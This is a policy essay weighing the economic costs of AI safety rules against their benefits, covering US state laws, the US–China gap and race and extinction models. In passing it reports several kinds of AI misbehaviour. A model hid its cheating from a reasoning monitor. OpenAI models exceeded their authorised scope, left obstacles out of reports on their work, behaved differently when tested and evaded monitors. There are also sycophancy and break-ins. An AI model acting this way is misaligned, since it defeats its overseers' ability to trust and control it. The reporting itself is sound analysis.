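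The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees, as one would expect if firms avoid growing past the threshold. But firms of that size could differ from others in some unrelated way, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Firms usually innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

The three economists then used a model of the whole economy to estimate the total cost. They found that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by about 5.7%, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. After 30 years, that difference would leave the economy about 3% smaller.

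This is good evidence that regulation can reduce innovation, including at firms that do not yet have to comply. The economy-wide figures are less certain because they depend on the model's assumptions. France also enforces these rules unusually strictly.

Aghion and colleagues found a fall in incremental patents but not in radical ones, perhaps because a firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants a success large enough to make crossing worthwhile. This is somewhat reassuring about major AI breakthroughs, but much of AI's progress also comes from small improvements that make models cheaper and more reliable.

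Labour rules also differ from AI safety rules in that a works council does little to improve what the firm sells. In 1995, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can push firms to find better methods. For example, Dutch flower growers were polluting soil and groundwater with pesticides and fertilisers. Under pressure to stop, they moved to closed greenhouse systems that recycled water, which reduced their use of chemicals and improved the flowers. The case shows that a rule can help innovation, but critics replied that such cases are exceptions and that most environmental rules cost firms more than they save.

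The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that JD Vance criticised in Paris, is a more recent test. It took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps on Google's app store between July 2016 and October 2019. It found that the law led more than a third of available apps to leave the store and that the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

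The apps that left Europe under its data protection law were probably junk, since developers would mostly abandon apps with few users. But according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages them from trying prevents good apps as well as bad ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the long-run loss to consumers is about a third of the value they get from apps.

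That estimate is uncertain because the law covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based, which left few unaffected apps for comparison. The estimate also leaves out the value of privacy. Apps did become less intrusive, although this partly continued an earlier trend.

Investors seem to have pulled back too. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared European technology start-ups with American ones in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018). After GDPR took effect, weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6% relative to America, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. But their data covered only the first few months, so some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

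These two studies are strong evidence against imposing the same paperwork on every small company building with AI, but much weaker evidence about rules for frontier developers. GDPR applied to hobbyists as well as large companies, and it restricted the data many apps used to sell advertising. A frontier safety law might cover ten companies without restricting how they make money.

None of these rules made companies wait for approval, which is what opponents of AI testing fear most. Drug regulation is a closer comparison. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that a new drug worked before anyone could sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had since fallen by more than half, though other researchers blamed part of the fall on a decline that had already begun. Approval requirements can evidently slow innovation a great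 deal. But drug trials take years and involve waiting for human bodies to respond, so a few weeks of testing an AI model should slow it far less.

### What the American state laws require

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, but three states have. The table's sources are TensorFeed, an AI news site, for California; The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for New York; and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for Illinois.

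| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in annual revenue |
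| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Large frontier developers |

These laws are much less burdensome than drug approval. A company can release a model without a state's permission, and mostly has to write down its precautions and report what goes wrong. The Illinois audits will probably be the most expensive requirement, since auditors need time, expertise and access. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which would be embarrassing but financially minor for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

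There are few reliable estimates of compliance costs. The best-known official estimate is from the European Commission, which calculated in 2021 that for an ordinary high-risk product worth €170,000, such as hiring software, complying with its proposed AI law would cost roughly 5% to 9% of that amount. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, used the same background research to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years, but the researchers who had done that work replied that the think tank had misread it. Neither estimate is much use for a frontier developer, whose models cost far more to build.

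OpenAI's own statements suggest that its extra costs are small. The company introduced a document explaining how it meets California's law and said some of its internal practices already went beyond legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). If so, the law mostly adds paperwork. OpenAI has since backed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. We'd expect this support from a company that can comply cheaply, but also from one that hopes compliance will be expensive for its rivals.

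The exemptions protect small companies but create a threshold, as in France. If compliance cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), a developer with revenue of just over $500 million and a 10% profit margin would pay about a tenth of its $50 million profit, nearly four times the burden that Aghion and colleagues estimated for French firms. A developer with $50 billion in revenue and the same margin would pay 0.1% of its profit.

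A company near the threshold could therefore have a reason to grow more slowly. But few frontier developers are near it, and one that expects its revenue to increase tenfold is unlikely to hold it at $499 million to avoid an audit. Legislators could weaken this incentive further by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

California's computing threshold has a different weakness. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to produce the same abilities, so a dangerous model could fall below the 10^26 threshold. Lawmakers will have to revise the number or find a better test. Otherwise, compliance costs will fall mainly because the law covers fewer models.

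### Whether safety work makes models weaker

The best example of safety research that helped sell AI is training on human feedback. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip after about 900 of these comparisons.

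*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Long Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI later applied the method to language models. People wrote examples of good answers, then ranked answers that the model produced. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used its predictions to reward the first. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger. The new models also made things up about half as often when they were supposed to use only a given text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later that year, used the same approach.

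However, training on human feedback made the models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing some of the original training text back in. Anthropic researchers found in the same year that feedback training made small models worse at many tasks but large ones slightly better. The loss can therefore shrink as models grow and researchers improve their methods.

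Human feedback also creates a safety problem, because it rewards answers that people like even if they are bad. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Work that improves a product therefore does not always make it safer.

More recent experiments found that cruder methods of safety training reduced a model's abilities more. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues took an open model that solves problems by reasoning at length and trained it to refuse harmful requests. When they taught it to refuse immediately, it gave very few harmful answers but became much worse at mathematics and science. When the training examples included some reasoning before the refusal, the model lost less ability but gave more harmful answers.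 This trade-off is real, but it may reflect the effects of training a finished model on a narrow set of examples more than what a large company can do with years of work.

Filters leave the model itself unchanged. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic put separate AI filters on what users asked and what the model answered. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 attempted jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but running the filters took 23.7% more computing power, a significant cost for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. By January 2026 Anthropic had a new version that took only about 1% more computing power.

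That result supports Huang's view that the industry can resolve the conflict through invention. But it took research, and a company under pressure to cut the 23.7% could have switched the filters off instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* described both kinds of saving in April 2025. OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews, partly by automating them, which reduces the work safety requires. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a risky model without similar protections, and weakening those requirements would reduce safety.

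Developers may have to accept a weaker model to keep one safeguard, and this tradeoff may be harder to remove with new techniques. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a model's written reasoning to catch it cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. They concluded that developers may have to avoid training a model's reasoning directly, even where doing so would improve the model, so that people can still monitor it.

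### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026 support both sides of this argument. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was more capable and better aligned than its predecessor. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that it led most rankings of ability. OpenAI also tested it without its usual safeguards in a scenario based on the Hugging Face breach. The model never exceeded its permissions, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48% of the time, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. If every release went like this, it would be hard to argue that alignment and capability conflict.

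On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what work it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was more capable at complex tasks, but could continue without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

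Jain described a trade-off between keeping the model in scope and "avoiding laziness", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, meaning it was less likely to give up when it met an obstacle. If an airline's website rejects a user's card during a booking, a lazy agent stops, while an overeager one might search the user's email for another card. The user probably wants an agent that keeps trying permitted options and then asks, but it is difficult to train a model to distinguish permitted options from unpermitted ones.

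This trade-off is awkward for Huang's argument because persistence is part of what customers pay for. But customers also don't want an agent that lies about its work, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold the model back. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but argues that a private company should not make such a decision. That seems right, since a company with less money or a weaker product might have decided differently on the same test results.

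OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. It had been aiming for October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for an update. In the meantime they could use GPT-6 Astra or buy from a competitor.

OpenAI's competitors kept advancing during the delay. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), a Japanese report, says that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it on an overall index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 62 on that index, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 but behind Fable 5.2 at 65. We can't tell how GPT-6.1 Astra would have done, so we don't know whether the delay lost OpenAI first place.

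Shelving one model evidently did not stop OpenAI's progress, because the successor was a better product. The successor completed tasks on the index at an average cost of $4.00 each, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it also scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work called Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost.

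It is less clear that the extra time produced a safer model. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety document, which states that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Misleading reports were one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores on a more capable model mean that safety is falling behind.

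OpenAI presumably thought GPT-6.2 Astra was good enough to release, and it added stronger monitoring. But its document compares the model with GPT-6 Astra, and a comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra is needed to settle whether OpenAI fixed what was wrong. The case shows that a company can cancel a release over safety and remain competitive, but not that a few weeks are enough to fix the problems.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the launch, says that safety cases and stricter evidence of alignment "slow the pace of model releases". The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates them on separate virtual machines, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It had briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model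 After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). These measures take staff and computing power that could have gone into a better model, though OpenAI might well need them anyway, having just broken into someone else's servers.

### How much capability a delay costs

METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. We can use this trend to estimate how much progress a delay would lose.

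If a delay lasts *d* months, the model available on a given day is the one that would otherwise have been available *d* months earlier, so its horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(*d*/3.6). That factor is about 1.2 for a 30-day delay and about 1.8 for a 90-day delay.

The best public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If everything had been delayed by 30 days, the limit would be about 22 hours, and with a 90-day delay it would be about 15. The federal government's testing window is also 30 days. A company whose limit was five hours lower for a month might lose some customers, but few patients or businesses would notice the difference a year later.

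A single delay shifts the curve to the right without changing its slope. After a 30-day pause, horizons still double every 3.6 months, so progress stays 30 days behind where it would have been. On any later date, the horizon would have been about 1.2 times as long without the pause.

Repeated delays do lower the growth rate. Suppose developers produce a new generation every six months and must finish each one before starting the next. A 30-day delay per generation would stretch the cycle to seven months and the doubling time from 3.6 months to 4.2. After two years, horizons would have grown about 53-fold instead of about 102-fold, so models would handle tasks about half as long as they would have without the delays. With a 90-day delay per generation, the doubling time would be 5.4 months and horizons would have grown about 22-fold, roughly a fifth as much as without delays. If testing takes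 longer with each generation, because agents work for longer and are harder to check, growth slows further each time.

These numbers hold only if the trend would otherwise continue, which nobody can guarantee. They also measure the length of tasks rather than their value. Doubling the horizon doesn't double what AI adds to the economy, particularly if hospitals and businesses haven't learned to use the models they already have.

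Whether delays add up depends mostly on what the developer may do while it waits. If a company can't sell a model for 30 days but can use it to train the next one, the public gets each model a month late, but the rate of progress stays the same. If the company has to stop training or stop using the model for research, the next generation starts late too. OpenAI's August pause of its largest planned training run was this second kind of delay.

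Anthropic has now adopted both a single delay and a repeated one. On METR's trend, its six-week postponement of pretraining would leave it behind where it would otherwise have been by a factor of about 1.3. Its 14-day wait with each new model is a smaller setback, but if models came out every six months and the wait delayed each one, the combined setback would be slightly larger than that of the six-week postponement within two years and would keep growing.

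People who want AI development to slow down will see this as an advantage, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time with each generation of models. A government that wants safety tests without slower progress should let developers train the next model while testers examine the last one. The risk is that a dangerous model would help build its successor before testers had finished checking the older model.

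## Whether slowing down would give China the lead

Even a delay that does little harm to American customers could be dangerous if a Chinese company overtook the United States in the meantime. Mike Johnson gave this as his reason for opposing a moratorium, and David Sacks drew a similar lesson from the success of a Chinese model in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The argument assumes that America's lead is small, that whoever leads will gain lasting power, that safety measures would use up the lead, and that China would not slow down too. If any of these assumptions is false, a government can take some precautions without giving China a dangerous lead.

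### How far ahead America is

Kimi K3, the model that impressed Sacks, comes from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of coding. It ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

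Some of the smallest estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI are percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. These figures compare test scores, and almost every good model scores highly on an easy test. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a test that involved rewriting a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

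A government deciding how long it can wait needs to know the gap between American and Chinese models in months. The American institute, then called CAISI, explains how to calculate it (CAISI, 2026). Its method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)), which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. The institute finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five subjects, then looks for an earlier American model with the same ability as the Chinese one. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months older. GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

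The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of only two months. The institute's figure is more trustworthy because the institute chose its tests before seeing any results, and some were unpublished, so DeepSeek could not have trained for them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also compared better with American models on its developer's published tests than on independent ones. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot published. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. On another test, it failed to run its own code on the target in all 41 attempts, while the best models succeeded in about half of theirs.

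The American institute belongs to a government with a stake in the answer. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the institute's chart shows the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis found it roughly constant. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index, on which Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated the gap from METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimate the gap only for hacking.

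| Estimate | Published | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models with best closed ones, many tests | 4 months on average since January |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
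| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight models with closed ones, length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | November 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, but they are a fair guide to the American lead because the best open models are mostly Chinese. The lead is probably between four and eight months. It shrinks when a strong Chinese model comes out and grows again until the next one. These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies sometimes hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the lead inside the laboratories may be some months longer.

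### Chips and distillation

Chinese companies trail mainly because they have less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. A company with fewer chips can't run as many experiments or such large training runs.

American export controls keep the best chips out of China, which has struggled to replace them. In September 2025 Huawei announced a cluster of more than 520,000 new chips. Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* casts doubt on this plan, because analysts expected Huawei's Chinese supplier to make enough high-speed memory in 2026 for at most 300,000 chips of an existing type.

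China has other advantages, but they do little to make up for this. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that electricity is of little use to a developer without chips. Chinese researchers also aren't going home in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still doing so in 2025.

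Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, has helped Chinese companies keep up. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than working out by trial and error how to produce good answers.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of distilling AI models aggressively and maliciously. In their advisory, they named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and called the distillation "industrial-scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Decoder had reported in July that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

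Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told the agency that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All of these sources have an interest in the answer. The test results don't settle the question, because Chinese models do better on well-known tests than on unpublished ones, which we'd expect from either distillation or training for the well-known tests.

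### Protecting the lead without dropping safety work

A government worried about its lead can protect it directly. The US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules for data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and hiding a model's written reasoning from users also makes copying harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that these changes could widen the gap to nine months, from between three and six.

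That rough estimate suggests a gain of three to six months. Dropping a 30-day test before each release would save one month per generation, and only if the test had been delaying work on the next model. Protecting models against theft therefore seems to preserve more of the lead, at least for the first few generations, without making anyone's model less safe. It also improves safety, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards.

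Protection also has drawbacks. Chipmakers lose sales, data centres in Asia have been left with unused capacity, and honest researchers can no longer read the hidden reasoning. The controls also push Chinese companies to build alternatives, and DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips. But anyone who believes that a few months will decide who leads the world should readily accept these drawbacks. In 2025 the White House instead hoped to keep China dependent on American technology by selling it some chips, according to Transformer. If the American lead is large enough to allow those sales, it is probably large enough to allow a month for testing a model.

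### What the leader would win

The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards and reap the economic and security rewards". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said in 2025 that winning meant market share.

If the goal is market share, being a few months ahead may matter less than price. By Mozilla's count, seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models, were Chinese open-weight models. They were popular even though they trailed the most capable models. American companies could compete by making cheaper models or releasing more open ones, and dropping a safety test would do little to help with either.

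The argument is stronger if AI is about to speed up its own development. On METR's trend, with task lengths doubling every 3.6 months, a country seven months ahead has models that can handle tasks nearly four times as long as its rival's models can. If the doubling time halved, the same lead would make those tasks about 15 times as long. An advantage that large in cyberattack or weapons research might allow a country to do lasting harm to its rival.

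A lead in AI might also fade. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still became its equal. AI may be different, because it has many more uses and can help build its own successor. But a short lead would decide everything only if AI improved itself very quickly, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. Anyone who uses that scenario to justify haste therefore has to explain how people would stay in control.

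### How quickly caution would use up the lead

Dario Amodei accepts this part of the argument to some extent. In a passage that Qian quotes, he wrote that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have". He thought that if they slowed down by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

Suppose America is seven months ahead, China's pace doesn't change, and American companies take six months to produce each new generation of AI, then wait before starting the next. If each wait lasts 14 days, the lead takes about eight years to disappear. With 30 days it takes about four years, and with 90 days about two. A month of testing is therefore unlikely to lose America the race, and a government would have time to notice the gap closing and change course. But the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants is longer than the whole lead. He would need either China's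 agreement or a much bigger lead, which is why he also wants tighter chip controls. Johnson's objection is a good argument against a long slowdown by America alone.

These figures probably overstate the danger, because China's pace depends partly on America's. Nobody outside a company can distil a model it hasn't released, so delaying a release for testing also delays the copies. Officials who call distillation the main reason for China's progress can't also assume that China would continue at full speed while America paused. But Chinese companies could still learn from everything America had already released, and might catch up before they had learned all they could from it.

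### What China does about safety

China has rejected a general slowdown. The Straits Times reported in September that Beijing had updated its AI safety framework that month, but mainly to stop people from using AI against its political system, ideology and critical infrastructure. Beijing did not intend the safeguards to hold back companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai.

Official language has since become more serious. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* appeared in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints,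 and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no stronger statement about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

China already has binding AI rules, which are better evidence of its willingness to regulate than an essay or a planning agency's promise of standards that may turn out weak or late. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion to submit a security assessment and register with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. In this respect China regulates chatbots more strictly than the American federal government does, and its companies have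 still advanced quickly.

However, these rules mainly aim to control what chatbots tell the public. They exempt AI that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public, so they would not cover a model used only to help build its successor, the use that worries Amodei most.

Chinese developers publish less about safety testing than American ones. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess severe risks and explain how it did so. Yet CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the company had reported no results for the model's safeguards, its hacking abilities or its resistance to hijacking by outsiders. The company may have run tests without publishing them.

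Outside tests suggest that Chinese safeguards are weaker but improving. NIST (2025) found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. GLM-5.2 did better, refusing most openly malicious hacking requests even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. Anyone who runs these models on their own computer can also remove the safeguards. The British institute calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", The Decoder reports.

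The break-ins of July 2026 all involved American models. That may only be because American companies run more powerful agents and disclose more when things go wrong, but the break-ins still make it harder to treat an American victory as the safe outcome.

All this makes a Chinese slowdown unlikely, but a narrower agreement is possible. Both governments fear cyberattacks and losing control of AI systems, and each could accept a ban on a few dangerous uses while still competing for the lead.

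### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model to show how competition affects safety. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The probability of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of safety. Each team also has a level of "enmity", which is how much it minds losing. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

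Suppose full precautions take ten months and remove all the risk, while five months remove half of it. America starts seven months ahead, and both sides have an enmity of 1. China gains nothing if it loses, so it is willing to skip precautions altogether. America can spend seven months on safety and still finish just ahead, which leaves a 30% risk of disaster. With a three-month lead, it could spend only three months on safety, and the risk would be 70%.

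If the enmity is instead 0.5, each side values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. With a three-month lead, America can then spend up to six months on safety. China could overtake it by spending slightly less than three months, but would have less than a 30% chance of success. Letting America win would give China a 60% chance of an outcome worth half as much, which is at least as good. The risk of disaster is now 40%. In general, the time the leader can spend on safety is its lead divided by the enmity. At the same enmity, a seven-month lead would allow 14 months, more than enough to take full precautions and eliminate the risk.

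Reducing hostility can therefore improve safety as much as lengthening the lead. Armstrong and his coauthors also found that adding teams can increase the danger, as can giving teams more information about their positions. If two fully hostile teams could each start anywhere within a ten-month range, and neither knew its own position or its rival's, each would spend five months on safety and the risk would be 50%. If both knew both positions, the average risk would be 67%, because teams that were nearly level would cut almost all their safety work. This suggests that publishing estimates of the gap could increase the risk, though in practice secrecy also lets governments imagine that a rival is closer than it is.

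The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that one winner takes everything and that only the winner's carelessness matters, but a careless company in second place could also release something dangerous. Teams in the model can't make agreements or inspect each other, and those behind learn nothing from the leader. The model also assumes that safety work never improves a product, although some of it does.

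It also treats a country as a single team. In late November 2026, the three leading American companies were within five points of each other on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the top one. The close race is between American companies, where the model predicts the most corner-cutting. A rule that slowed all of them equally would ease that race and use up only part of the lead over China. This gives the United States a reason to regulate its own companies even if China does nothing.

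### If losing is the greater danger

A Chinese lead in AI could itself be a safety risk. If Chinese developers take fewer precautions, an American rule that lets them take the lead may make a disaster more likely. The lead would also give an authoritarian government more influence over what people read. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that the institute no longer publishes such results.

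The possibility that slowing down would give China the lead is the best reason to worry about the race, but how much caution it rules out depends on the probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of disaster is 10% if America wins without testing, 6% if it wins with testing, and 30% if China wins. If China has a 10% chance of winning when America doesn't test, the overall risk without testing is 12%. Testing lowers that risk unless it raises China's chance of winning to 25% or more. A one-month test is unlikely to do that, but a two-year pause by America alone easily could. If a Chinese victory were no more dangerous than an untested American one, testing would reduce the risk even if it made China much more likely to win.

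People who favour caution can reply that a lead gives a government time to be cautious, so a government that never uses any of that time for safety gets no safety from its lead. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America had to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. In practice they seemed to treat a bigger lead as always better, and on that basis "get ahead first" could postpone safety measures forever. A government that means to be cautious later could say now how many months of its lead it is willing to give up for safety, and how small the gap would have to become before it stopped slowing down.

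## How much risk a gain in growth can justify

If a month of testing slows growth but reduces danger, a government needs a way to compare the two. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) develops a method for the most extreme danger, human extinction, by asking how long a society should keep using AI that makes it richer every year but might also kill everyone.

### Growth against extinction

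Suppose consumption per person grows at a rate *g* while society uses AI, and each year of use carries a chance *d* of extinction. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−*dT*). Society should choose the *T* that maximises its chance of survival multiplied by how good life is for the survivors.

To compare a lost life with extra consumption, Jones puts a value on a year of life. The life of a 40-year-old American is typically valued at $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. That is about six times average consumption of $40,000. The loss from another year of AI is therefore *d* × 6 and the gain is *g*, both measured as shares of consumption. Society should continue while the gain is larger, and stop when the value of a year of life, as a multiple of consumption, reaches *g*/*d*.

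With *g* at 10% and *d* at 1%, *g*/*d* is 10. The value of a year of life is 6 today, which is below 10, so society should start using AI. As people grow richer, extra spending benefits them less, but they would still lose everything by dying, so the value of a year of life rises. Society should stop using AI when that value reaches 10.

The time this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure by risk aversion. If risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. The value of a year of life is then 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown, and it reaches 10 when people consume about 55 times as much as today. At 10% growth, that takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

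If risk aversion is 2, each doubling of consumption improves life only half as much as the one before. The value of a year of life is 7 times the ratio of consumption to its starting level, minus 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher. Society stops taking the risk at that point, after about 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If risk aversion is 3, it stops after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% chance.

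The results differ so much because a risk aversion of 2 limits how good consumption can make life. On a scale where life today scores 6, unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7, and it makes little sense to risk everyone's life for an improvement of one sixth.

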